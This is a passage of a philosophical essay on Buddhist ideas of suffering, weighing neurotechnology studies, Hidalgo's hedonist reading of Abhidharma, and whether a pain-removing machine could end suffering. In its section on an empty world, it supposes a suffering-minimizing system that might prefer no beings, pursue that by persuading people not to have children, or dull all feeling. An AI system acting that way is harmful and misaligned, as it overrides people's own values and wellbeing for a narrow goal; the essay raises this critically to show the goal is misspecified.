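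Equanimity here means letting experiences come and go without grasping at them or pushing them away. Of the qualities these laboratories try to increase, it is probably the closest to reduced craving. *Enhancing Equanimity With Noninvasive Brain Stimulation* observes that most earlier stimulation studies tried to improve mental control rather than equanimity.

Researchers usually target the posterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the back of the brain. It belongs to the *default mode network*, a group of regions that are active when people daydream or think about themselves. Experienced meditators show weaker connections within this network while they meditate, so researchers try to weaken the connections in other people. *Focused ultrasound* does this without surgery, by sending inaudibly high-pitched sound waves through the skull to a small spot in the brain.

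Lord, Sanguinetti and colleagues (2024), in *Transcranial focused ultrasound to the posterior cingulate cortex modulates default mode network*, randomly assigned 30 healthy people, with an average age of about 20, to real or sham ultrasound. Fifteen received real ultrasound in half-minute bursts over five minutes. A researcher held an unplugged device against the heads of the other 15. Everyone had brain scans before and after.

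Connections within the default mode network weakened significantly after real ultrasound but not after the sham, yet a direct comparison of the two groups found no significant difference. When groups are small, a change can easily be significant in one and fall just short of significance in the other.

The mindfulness scores had the same problem. The researchers fitted a model that also allowed for differences between individuals. On average it gives:

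$$\text{score} = 24.5 + 9.2\,P + 2.2\,S - 4.1\,PS$$

Here $P$ is 0 before the session and 1 after it, and $S$ is 0 for real ultrasound and 1 for the sham. Scores rose by 9.2 points with real ultrasound and by 9.2 − 4.1 = 5.1 points with an unplugged device. If ultrasound had no effect, a gap of 4.1 points or more would appear by chance about 17% of the time. Lord and colleagues suspect that lying in a scanner and answering questions about mindfulness made people more mindful.

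The group that received real stimulation gave significantly higher ratings than the sham group to the statement "I lost all sense of ego". But only three of the questionnaire's 21 statements showed a significant difference, and chance alone would produce about one. Many participants may also have worked out which treatment they had, since 11 of the 15 in the real group guessed that they had received stimulation, compared with 3 of the 15 in the sham group. A stronger beam might have a larger effect, because bone blocked about 92% of the average intensity in a test with a piece of human skull.

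*Facilitating Mindfulness Training with Ultrasonic Neuromodulation* (Lord, Lord and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized controlled trial that combined ultrasound with mindfulness practice in 24 beginners on a two-week course. With active ultrasound, the default mode network became more separate from a network involved in deliberate control, as it often is in long-term meditators. This change predicted greater self-reported acceptance and more voluntary meditation. A Buddhist teacher might value the extra meditation most, because it would mean the device was getting people to follow the Buddhist path themselves. The brain pattern is harder to interpret, because someone whose brain activity resembles an experienced meditator's may not share that meditator's understanding.

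Studies of experienced meditators have also been encouraging, but their evidence is weaker. In *Enhancing Meditative Development with Transcranial Focused Ultrasound*, 28 meditators received ultrasound twice during a ten-day silent retreat. They described more equanimity on stimulation days. Their scores for nondual awareness, in which the line between self and world seems to fade, also rose significantly. The study had no sham group, and ten days of silent meditation could raise such scores on its own.

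*Facilitating Meditation with Focused Ultrasound Neuromodulation* (Cain, Brandmeyer and colleagues, 2024) did include a sham. Experienced meditators each had four sessions, three with ultrasound aimed at different brain regions and one with the sham. In preliminary data from ten of them, meditation felt deeper and heart rate slowed when the ultrasound reached the caudate, a structure deep in the brain. Stimulating the posterior cingulate cortex, the region the Arizona researchers chose, did not have this effect. With only ten people, the difference could be due to chance, but it leaves some doubt about which region to target for equanimity.

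### Learning from one's own brain

*Neurofeedback* shows people a measure of their brain activity so that they can learn to change it. *High-precision neurofeedback accelerates the mental health benefits of meditation* (Dolan, 2026) reports a trial in which 40 beginners meditated in a powerful scanner on two consecutive days while watching a thermometer on a screen. For half of them, the thermometer fell when activity in their own posterior cingulate cortex fell. The others saw a recording from somebody else's brain. Both groups rated the feedback as equally accurate, so expectation is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

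Everyone then meditated at home for a week, in five-minute sessions. The people who had seen their own brain activity reported less depression, anxiety and stress, and they stayed more aware during the week while the others became less aware. But they got worse at counting their breaths, an objective test often used to measure mindfulness. The researchers suggest that this group had practised letting go of thoughts, whereas counting requires keeping one in mind. That is plausible, and it means that one accepted sign of mindfulness can improve while another gets worse after the same training.

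Saampras Ganesan, who led the trial, told Dolan that most wearable devices on sale are not yet reliable enough to bring clear benefits. The scanner in his trial is too rare and expensive for ordinary use.

### Suppressing craving and ending it

Suppose a later device reliably produced equanimity. If the man on the train wore it while he looked at the fields, a message from his brother might not make him angry. But if the battery died and the next message enraged him, his resentment would have been there all along. On Asanga's account, he would have had conditioned suffering even while the device kept him calm.

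In traditional accounts of the Buddha's life, he mastered two very deep meditative absorptions under two teachers before his awakening, and he left both teachers because these states did not end suffering. A program can now recognize some forms of absorption. *Machine Learning-Based Classification of Jhana Advanced Concentrative Absorption Meditation* (2026) suggests that real-time feedback might one day help people reach them, but states that it has not demonstrated this. Even if a machine helped someone reach an absorption, she could still come out of it with her ignorance intact.

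A weaker sense of self isn't necessarily progress. People with depersonalization, a psychiatric condition, feel detached from themselves and usually find this distressing. The feeling of being a self can also disappear for an hour without any change in the ignorance that causes it.

Calm still has a place in the training. In MN 107, a monk clears away five hindrances, including drowsiness and restlessness, before he enters the absorptions, because they "weaken discernment". A device that reduced restlessness could help at that stage, much as the surgeon helps by removing a cataract, but the monk would still have to look for himself. Whether a system may weaken people's desires without their consent is a separate question, which would become more pressing if such systems worked.

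### The argument from removing beings

An argument about an empty world seems to make all this training unnecessary:

1. On the narrow reading, conditioned suffering exists only in beings who are subject to ignorance and craving.
2. If there were no such beings, there would be no conditioned suffering.
3. A system whose only aim was to minimize suffering would therefore prefer an empty world to one in which anybody suffered.

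In 1958, R. N. Smart argued against negative utilitarianism on the grounds that a ruler who cared only about reducing suffering would have a duty to destroy humanity painlessly if he could. Buddhists also reject that conclusion, but they have to explain why their own aim of ending suffering doesn't lead to it.

The traditional explanation is that unawakened beings are reborn, so killing them doesn't remove them. Destroying the whole world wouldn't help either. In discourse 27 of the *Digha Nikaya* ("Long Discourses"), the world contracts at the end of an age, most beings are reborn in a radiant heaven, and they return when a new world forms. If this is true, the argument fails, but someone who doubts rebirth needs another reply.

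The Buddha's first sermon lists craving for non-existence among the causes of suffering. A person who longs not to exist is therefore still craving, and so has not understood how suffering ends. *The Questions of King Milinda*, a dialogue between a king and the monk Nagasena, applies this to awakened people. The king asks why they go on living if they still feel bodily pain. Nagasena answers that they neither long for death nor cling to life, and that wise people don't shake unripe fruit from a tree but wait for it to ripen.

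This reply shows that wanting an empty world is not a sign of wisdom. But if there is no rebirth, it doesn't show that suffering would continue in an empty world. It also concerns people's motives, but a machine could carry out its instructions without longing for anything.

Buddhist ethics also forbids killing people to end their suffering. SN 54.9 and the *Vinaya*, the monastic code, describe monks near Vesali. The Buddha taught them to reflect on the unattractive side of the body to weaken their lust, then went into seclusion for two weeks. Many of the monks came to loathe their own bodies. Some killed themselves, and others were killed by another person.

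When the Buddha returned and learned of the deaths, he did not treat them as an escape from suffering. He taught the remaining monks mindfulness of breathing, which he described as peaceful and pleasant. In the Vinaya, he also laid down the third *parajika*, one of the four rules for monks punished by lifelong expulsion. It forbids a monk to take a human life deliberately, and later additions forbid him to encourage anyone to die.

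The Vinaya also addresses the idea that killing can be a kindness. In its account of events at Vesali, a man kills some of the monks, and a spirit allied with Mara, the tempter in Buddhist stories, praises him for setting them free. The Vinaya presents this as evil advice. In another case, monks who feel compassion for a sick companion speak to him in favour of death, and he dies. The Buddha rules that they have broken the third parajika despite their motive.

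A system that obeyed these rules would not kill, however much suffering it expected killing to prevent. Lay Buddhists also undertake not to kill. But a ban on killing doesn't make an empty world a bad outcome, so a system could still try to bring one about without killing anyone, for instance by persuading people not to have children.

A fuller reply depends on what Buddhists value besides the absence of suffering. Harris argues that Buddhist texts don't settle this, because they are compatible both with the view that a good life consists in being free of pain and with the view that virtues are good in themselves. He cites the scholar Damien Keown, who holds that nirvana consists of virtuous states that are valuable for their own sake. If Keown is right, an empty world would lack something valuable because it would contain none of these states.

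The four tasks in the first sermon fit this view well, because a person has to carry out each one. Similarly, a school with no pupils has no failing pupils, but it hasn't taught anyone to read. This is the most promising reply for Buddhists who don't believe in rebirth. It means that "minimize suffering" leaves out part of what they want, so an engineer who gave a machine only that instruction would have misunderstood them.

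### Recognizing an awakened person

A machine that tried to end ignorance and craving in living people would need a way to tell whether it had succeeded. Buddhist stories suggest this is difficult. In SN 3.11, King Pasenadi sees some ascetics pass by and tells the Buddha that they must be awakened. The Buddha replies that a man who lives as the king does would find this hard to know, and that one learns about another person's virtue only by living with him for a long time and paying attention. The king then admits that the ascetics are his spies, who will soon go home, wash off the dust and enjoy themselves.

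People can also misjudge their own spiritual progress. Buddhaghosa tells of an elderly monk who had believed for decades that he was awakened, because meditation had suppressed his craving and fear. A younger monk who suspected he was wrong asked him to create a charging elephant with his psychic powers. He did, and it frightened him so much that he started to run away. The monastic code expels a monk who lies about having reached a higher state, but not one who honestly overestimates himself.

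Waiting longer may not settle the matter. In *Points of Controversy*, the Theravadins argue with other early schools about whether an awakened person can fall back. If he can, even thirty years without craving wouldn't prove that he was free for good. Questionnaires about craving or equanimity can likewise record that craving has weakened, but not that it will never return.

A brain scan would be convincing evidence of awakening only if researchers already knew what an awakened brain looked like. Researchers could train the San Francisco pain implant on patients' ratings because people usually know when they are in pain. Self-ratings wouldn't work for ignorance, because people who have it are mistaken about their own minds. The elderly monk, for example, would have rated himself free of ignorance.

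Researchers could train a program on scans of people whom everyone accepted as awakened, but Buddhist schools would not agree on whom to include. If one school supplied the names, the program would learn to recognize the people that school admires. It might detect their slow breathing and steady attention, which an ambitious student could learn to imitate.

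## Would removing all felt pain remove suffering in the Buddhist sense?

Most traditional Buddhists would deny that a system had ended suffering just because it had removed all felt pain. According to Buddhist texts, a being who never feels pain can still be subject to suffering, and an awakened person can still be in severe pain.

The philosopher Javier Hidalgo gives the best reason to doubt that suffering in the Buddhist sense extends far beyond felt pain. He argues that one Buddhist tradition's own account of reality implies that only pleasure is good in itself. If he is right, a system that tracked all pain, including future pain, would miss little of what Buddhists call suffering.

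### The painless god and the wounded Buddha

In the lower heavens of Buddhist cosmology, gods enjoy much the same things as fortunate people. People who mastered the meditative absorptions are reborn in the higher heavens, in the sphere of fine matter. Abhidharma scholars hold that neither bodily pain nor distress arises there.

AN 4.123, a discourse in the *Anguttara Nikaya* ("Numerical Discourses"), describes what happens to these gods. In the Access to Insight translation, someone who has mastered the first absorption is reborn among the gods of Brahma's retinue, who live for an eon. If he is an ordinary person, he then goes to hell, to an animal womb or to the hungry ghosts. Tan (2008) uses the heading "Even the gods go to hell" for this point in *The First Discourse on (the Diversity in) Individuals*. A disciple of the Buddha may be reborn in the same heaven and live there just as long,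 but he then reaches nirvana.

Both gods feel the same bliss for the same eon, and the Buddha distinguishes them only by where they go next. Someone who cared only about pain could accept this, since the ordinary god's eon of bliss is followed by a great deal of pain in hell. The case shows that a system measuring only present pain would badly misjudge the ordinary god's position, but it doesn't show that pain is the wrong thing to measure.

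To show that, a Buddhist needs to find a fault in the god's life while it lasts, and craving is one candidate. In *Mental Absorption (1)*, another edition of the discourse, the meditator "savors that, longs for that" before he dies and joins the gods. But the same words describe the disciple, so longing alone can't explain why only the ordinary god falls.

The fourth heaven in the discourse is a clearer test because it corresponds to an absorption with neither pleasure nor pain. Its gods live for five hundred eons with no painful feeling and no pleasant feeling to lose. If they are subject to suffering during that time, it can only be conditioned suffering.

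Keown's *Buddhist Ethics* cites a discourse in which happy, long-lived gods in lofty palaces hear the Buddha's teaching and are "filled with fear, a sense of urgency, and terror". They had not noticed any problem until then. A system whose only task was to keep these gods free of painful feeling would have to prevent them from hearing the teaching.

The Buddha's splinter is the opposite case. *A Nirvana that Is Burning in Hell* (Harris, 2017) quotes the discourse, which calls the pains in his foot "racking, sharp, piercing". He endures them mindfully and without distress, so he feels only the first of the two arrows. A pain monitor would show the god at zero and the Buddha near the top of the scale, yet Buddhists would consider the Buddha better off.

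The Buddha's pain was worth relieving, and by tradition a physician named Jivaka dressed his wounded foot. But relieving the pain didn't bring him any closer to awakening, just as the god's freedom from pain doesn't bring her any closer.

On the narrow reading, the god feels no pain but still has conditioned suffering, while the Buddha is free of conditioned suffering even though he feels pain. On the wide reading, both have conditioned suffering, and the Buddha is better off because he will not be reborn.

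### Joy in the worst of the hells

Some Mahayana texts go much further than the story of the splinter. Shantideva writes that bodhisattvas with trained minds dive into Avici, the worst of the Buddhist hells, "like swans into a pool of lotuses" to help the beings burning there. They become "oceans of joy" when those beings are freed.

Harris takes this image to mean that no amount of physical pain can disrupt the well-being of a fully virtuous person. One can consider this claim without believing in hells. Harris explains it with two ideas that early Buddhists already held. The first is that the distress people add to pain harms their lives far more than the pain itself does. The second is that people are massively wrong about what makes them happy.

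Earlier texts also describe people who keep a good state of mind through great pain. In one discourse the Buddha tells his monks to feel goodwill even towards bandits who are sawing off their limbs. In a later story, a king named Maitrabala feeds hungry demons with his own flesh. He feels the knife, but takes such continual joy in giving that the pain is slow to enter his mind.

The starting point is believable, because some people are joyful in painful conditions, such as a runner at the end of a marathon. But no such evidence supports extending it to *any* amount of pain. Severe pain makes it hard to think about anything else, and nobody is known to be immune to this at every intensity. Harris calls the position one of the most controversial in the history of ethics.

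The early texts are also inconsistent about how much pain matters. Harris notes that they include stories of highly advanced monks, including one named Channa, who ended their lives because of their pain. These stories would be hard to understand if pain made no difference to such people. Harris replies that the early tradition may have had no single view of how bad pain is, and that his argument requires only that it ranked pain as less important than virtue. This reply is reasonable, but it supports a weaker claim than the one about Avici.

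It is also unclear whether the bodhisattva is an exception to hedonism, the view that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks pain. Harris distinguishes the king's joy from pleasant feeling because Buddhist scholars class joy as a mental formation. But in Theravada Abhidharma, this kind of joy arises only with a pleasant mental feeling, so a hedonist could say that the bodhisattva does well in hell because his pleasure outweighs the pain of his burns.

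Whichever explanation is right, the image gives no reason to neglect other people's pain. Shantideva's bodhisattva enters the fire because the fire matters to the beings already in it, who are not fully virtuous and whose pain does disrupt their lives.

### Hidalgo's case for counting only feelings

Hidalgo's *An Abhidharmic Theory of Welfare* starts from the Abhidharma scholars' view that the world is made of basic elements called *dharmas*. A dharma is a particular quality at a particular place and time, such as this patch of red or this warmth, and on many accounts it lasts only a moment.

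Vasubandhu gives a test for telling dharmas from everything else. If a pitcher breaks, people stop thinking of it as a pitcher, so "pitcher" was only a name for its parts. But dividing a coloured surface still leaves colour. Only things that survive this kind of analysis, whether physical or mental, ultimately exist. Statements about pitchers can still be *conventionally* true, which on Hidalgo's interpretation means that accepting them reliably leads to successful practice.

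His argument then runs:

1. Only dharmas ultimately exist.
2. Something can be good in itself only if it ultimately exists.
3. So only dharmas can be good in themselves.
4. The only dharmas that could plausibly be good in themselves are pleasant feelings.
5. So only pleasant feelings are good in themselves.

Hidalgo supports the second premise by arguing that the alternative is circular. When he tells a mechanic that his car's engine light is on, the statement is conventionally true, even though no car ultimately exists, because saying it gets the car fixed and leaves him better off. "Successful" practice therefore means practice that promotes well-being. If "friendship is good in itself" were true only in this conventional way, it would be true because accepting it promotes well-being, but nobody could tell whether accepting it promotes well-being without already knowing what well-being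 is.

Hidalgo reaches the fourth premise by elimination. Friendship and knowledge require persons, who are not dharmas. A satisfied desire involves someone who desires and something desired, so it has parts and is not a dharma either. Attention, perception and volition are dharmas, but it is hard to see why bare attention would be good apart from what it leads to. Pleasant feeling is a dharma, and it is good because of how it feels. Hidalgo admits that he has no conclusive argument that nothing else on the list qualifies.

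The scriptures often condemn pleasure, as in the simile of the leper at the charcoal pit. Hidalgo answers that pleasure is bad only because it stimulates craving, so the pleasures of an awakened person, who no longer craves, do no harm.

Hidalgo doesn't apply his conclusion to the three forms of dukkha, but it implies that the suffering of change is bad only because pain follows when a pleasure ends. Likewise, conditioned suffering is bad only because a mind governed by ignorance and craving keeps producing pain. A system that counted only present pain would miss both forms, just as it would miss the god's fall into hell, but one that counted all future pain would include the harm they cause, even if its builders didn't know the Buddhist categories.

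A goal of removing all felt pain would still leave out pleasure. Hidalgo imagines that an evildoer implants a device in someone's brain that blocks every pleasant feeling but otherwise leaves her free to raise her children and pursue her projects. Almost everyone would agree that the device is terrible for her. A machine told only to remove pain might do something similar, because one way to remove pain is to dull all feeling.

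The argument also challenges Harris's account of conditioned suffering as "holistic", meaning that it is a fault in the whole system to which each experience belongs. Hidalgo says that if no wholes ultimately exist, the value of a state of affairs is just the sum of the values of its parts. The mind in which a neutral moment occurs then can't make that moment bad, though bad moments may follow it.

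The elimination in the fourth premise is the weakest step. Greed and delusion are also dharmas on the Abhidharma lists, so they meet Hidalgo's condition for being good or bad in themselves. If they are bad in themselves, an ordinary god has something bad in her mind whenever either arises, however blissful she feels, and a system that counted only pain would not detect it.

Hidalgo discusses a closely related objection based on Abhidharma texts, which call some dharmas wholesome and others unwholesome. He points out that the texts call even the fear of wrongdoing wholesome, and such fear seems good only because it prevents harm, so "wholesome" need not mean "good in itself". But compassion could still be good in itself, and greed bad in itself, whatever their effects.

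The second premise depends on his account of conventional truth, which he acknowledges is one of several in the Buddhist tradition. For instance, if a practice succeeds when it lets people predict what will happen, then "the engine light is on" can be true without reference to well-being, and the circularity disappears.

### A perfect simulation

Hidalgo also considers the philosopher Robert Nozick's imagined "experience machine", which is very close to a machine that removes all felt pain. It could give people any experiences they wanted while they floated in a tank. Nozick thought most people would refuse to enter it for life, because they want to do things and not just feel as if they were doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to be in contact with reality. If he is right, people care about more than how their lives feel.

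Hidalgo replies that Buddhists can't use these reasons. The wish to be a certain sort of person assumes a lasting self, which they say nobody has inside or outside the tank. Ordinary experience doesn't give people contact with reality either, because they perceive lasting objects where there are only momentary dharmas. Someone in the tank could still discover this by reflecting on her experience.

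The sights in a painless simulation would arise and pass away like any others, and a person inside could notice that, but she might have little reason to look. Keown makes the same complaint about heaven, where the pleasures are so great that the gods have little incentive to cultivate virtue. A traditional Buddhist would expect people to leave the simulation as unprepared as the gods are when they fall from heaven.

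### Which theory of a good life do the texts support?

Hidalgo doesn't claim that ancient Buddhists were hedonists, and he says plainly that they were not. His claim is that Abhidharma commits its followers to hedonism whether they noticed it or not. Harris, in his earlier work on the three forms, argues that Buddhist texts don't commit anyone to a single theory of well-being. He compares them with three kinds of theory that philosophers discuss today:

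- *Mental state theories* hold that a good life consists in having certain states of mind. Hedonism is the best-known example. Harris calls its prospects in Buddhism "grim", because Buddhists find so much wrong with the pursuit of pleasure, but he thinks a theory that valued a mind free of craving and suffering could work.
- *Desire theories* hold that a good life consists in getting what one wants. Buddhists would have to limit this to the wants of someone who fully understood dukkha. Wanting need not be craving, since the Buddha can want to go on his daily alms round without craving anything from it.
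- *Objective list theories* hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want them. A Buddhist list would contain mainly the virtues that lead to liberation.

A system that removed pain would fall short on all of these Buddhist versions of well-being. The fourth-heaven god has no pain, but her mind is not permanently free of craving. If she understood her position, she would want to change it. She also lacks wisdom, which would belong on a Buddhist list of what makes a life go well. Hedonism is the only view on which removing pain and supplying plenty of pleasure would give her everything she needs.

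Harris and Hidalgo both observe that ancient Buddhist authors didn't clearly separate what is good in itself from what is good for its effects. Harris infers that we can't determine from the texts which theory is right, while Hidalgo infers that the texts can't be used to refute his. Their underlying disagreement is about whether a theory of what exists can settle a question about value that the texts leave open. Harris's position is stronger, because Hidalgo's fourth premise rests on his judgment of which dharmas seem valuable, not on the theory of dharmas itself.

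Keown reads the early discourses as recognizing several goods. He sorts the worldly ones into prosperity, social status, personal relationships, physical and mental well-being, pleasure, and a good rebirth. He finds no single value to which all of these reduce, and he ranks virtue above them. On this account, a man without close relationships whose implant kept him free of pain would still lack something, even if he never felt lonely.

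### Food before teaching

This does not mean that Buddhists can treat pain as a distraction. Ancient Buddhist Texts' *The Story about a Certain Lay Disciple*, the traditional background to verse 203 of the Dhammapada, tells of a poor man in the town of Alavi. The Buddha saw that he was ready for *stream-entry*, the first stage of awakening, and travelled thirty leagues to teach him. The man's ox strayed that morning, so he spent much of the day looking for it in the forest and arrived without having eaten.

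The Buddha had refused to begin without the man. He now asked whether any food was left and had the man fed before teaching the four noble truths. The monks were indignant because the Buddha had never done this before. He explained that a man suffering from hunger could not have understood the teaching. The meal calmed the man's mind, and by the end of the sermon he had reached stream-entry.

The verse that follows calls hunger "the supreme sickness" and conditions "the supreme suffering". "Conditions" translates the *sankhara* of *sankhara-dukkhata*, or conditioned suffering. The Buddha had the man fed first, partly so that he could learn, but the verse ranks conditioned suffering as the greater problem.

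Another story gives a more direct reason to relieve pain. In the Vinaya, the Buddha and Ananda find a monk with dysentery lying in his own filth. The other monks don't look after him because he does nothing for them. The Buddha and Ananda wash him and lift him onto a bed. The Buddha then tells the monks that whoever would tend to him should tend to the sick. He doesn't say the monk must recover in order to meditate. This fits Keown's view that health supports the training of monks but is also a basic good for human beings, valuable in itself.

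A system that fed hungry people or helped nurses look after the sick would therefore be doing something these texts praise. In Alavi, however, the Buddha gave a sermon after the meal, so a system that could provide only the meal would have done only the first part of his work that day.

### Dropping conditioned suffering

Some modern interpreters don't accept that a calm, comfortable moment is suffering in any sense. The Secular Buddhist Network essay never mentions conditioned suffering by name, but its argument is hard to reconcile with the idea. The essayist denies that ordinary human life and its desires are bad in themselves, and calls the idea that every desire is craving "absolutist nonsense". He wants practice to address *absolutization*, the assumption that one has the whole story.

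Absolutization resembles ignorance, since people make both mistakes without noticing. But the essayist describes absolutization as something that happens in particular judgments. On the secular view, nothing is wrong with the man on the train until his resentment of his brother takes over his thinking.

The essayist drops conditioned suffering but doesn't think that removing pain is enough. In a comment below the essay, a doctor describes looking after a ward of leprosy patients in Papua New Guinea. For patients with one type of the disease, treatment aimed to preserve the sense of pain in their hands and feet, because people who can't feel small injuries gradually lose their fingers and toes. The essayist agrees that pain has practical value and says this is another reason not to treat it as the basic problem. He also describes recently watching a friend calm a small son who had banged his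 head, by telling him to breathe deeply. The boy was soon playing again. The essayist thinks the breathing helped because it stopped the pain from dominating the boy's attention.

A different secular interpreter could come much closer to Hidalgo's view. If she rejected both rebirth and conditioned suffering, and thought craving was bad only because it makes people miserable, she would have no specifically Buddhist objection to a system that prevented all misery for the rest of someone's life. She could object only on grounds of freedom, honesty or safety.

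### A hundred moments

Some invented numbers make the disagreement easier to see. Buddhists don't score lives by counting moments, so the count is only an illustration.

Suppose an ordinary woman has 100 moments of experience, with 30 painful, 50 neutral and 20 pleasant. An AI system then turns the painful moments into 10 neutral and 20 pleasant ones, leaving her with 60 neutral and 40 pleasant. An awakened man has the same 100 moments that she had at first. To keep the comparison fair, all the painful moments are bodily, since he might not feel grief.

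| | Woman before | Woman after | Awakened man, narrow reading | Awakened man, wide reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painful suffering | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Moments open to the suffering of change | 20 | 40 | 0 | 0 or 20 |
| Conditioned suffering | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Pleasant minus painful moments | −10 | +40 | −10 | −10 |

The woman no longer experiences painful suffering, but twice as many of her moments are now open to the suffering of change. Her conditioned suffering is unchanged, because all 100 moments still arise and pass away in a mind with ignorance and craving. A hedonist who subtracts painful moments from pleasant ones would report an improvement from −10 to +40.

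That score leaves out the pain that can follow when pleasures end. If half of her 40 pleasant moments each lead to one painful moment later, those 20 painful moments lower her total to +20. The same rule must apply to her original life, where 20 pleasant moments would lead to 10 more painful ones and lower the total from −10 to −20, so she is still far better off with the system.

More generally, let $r$ be the average number of later painful moments that each pleasant moment brings. The system's benefit is the new total minus the old one:

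$$(40-40r)-(-10-20r)=50-20r$$

The benefit disappears only when $r$ reaches 2.5, and few holidays are followed by 2.5 times as much misery as they contained pleasure. But if pleasure feeds a craving that lasts through many lives, $r$ could be very large, and the system would have done the woman great harm. The hedonist and the traditional Buddhist could therefore agree about how to score her life and still disagree about whether the system helped her, because they disagree about rebirth.

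If the system could also prevent every later pain, in this life and any others, $r$ would be zero. Her pleasures would still end, but their ending would never hurt. A Buddhist could then object only to the row for conditioned suffering, and Hidalgo would say that the 100 in that row no longer stands for anything bad.

The awakened man's entry for the suffering of change is uncertain on the wide reading. Harris holds that liberated people don't experience this form at all, which would make the entry zero. But a discourse that Harris and Hidalgo both quote says that even in a trained disciple, painful feeling arises when pleasant feeling ceases. The disciple differs from other people only in that he doesn't grieve over it. The awakened man's 20 pleasant moments therefore count if the suffering of change means that pleasure gives way to pain, but not if it means grief over the loss.

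The bottom row gives the awakened man −10, the same as the woman before the system helped her and 50 less than she has now. Buddhists would rank him above her both before and after that help. On the narrow reading, they can point to the row for conditioned suffering, where he has 0 and she has 100. On the wide reading, both have 100 in that row, and he does better than her only in the row for the suffering of change, where he has at most 20 and she now has 40. The table omits his main advantage on that reading, which is that he will not be reborn.

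Hidalgo's hedonist might still rank the awakened man above the woman by counting pain over a longer period. Her craving will go on producing pain unless the system works perfectly forever, while he has no craving and no further lives in which to feel pain. This answer depends on rebirth, because if both die at the end of their hundred moments and are not reborn, the hedonist has to say that the woman had the better life.
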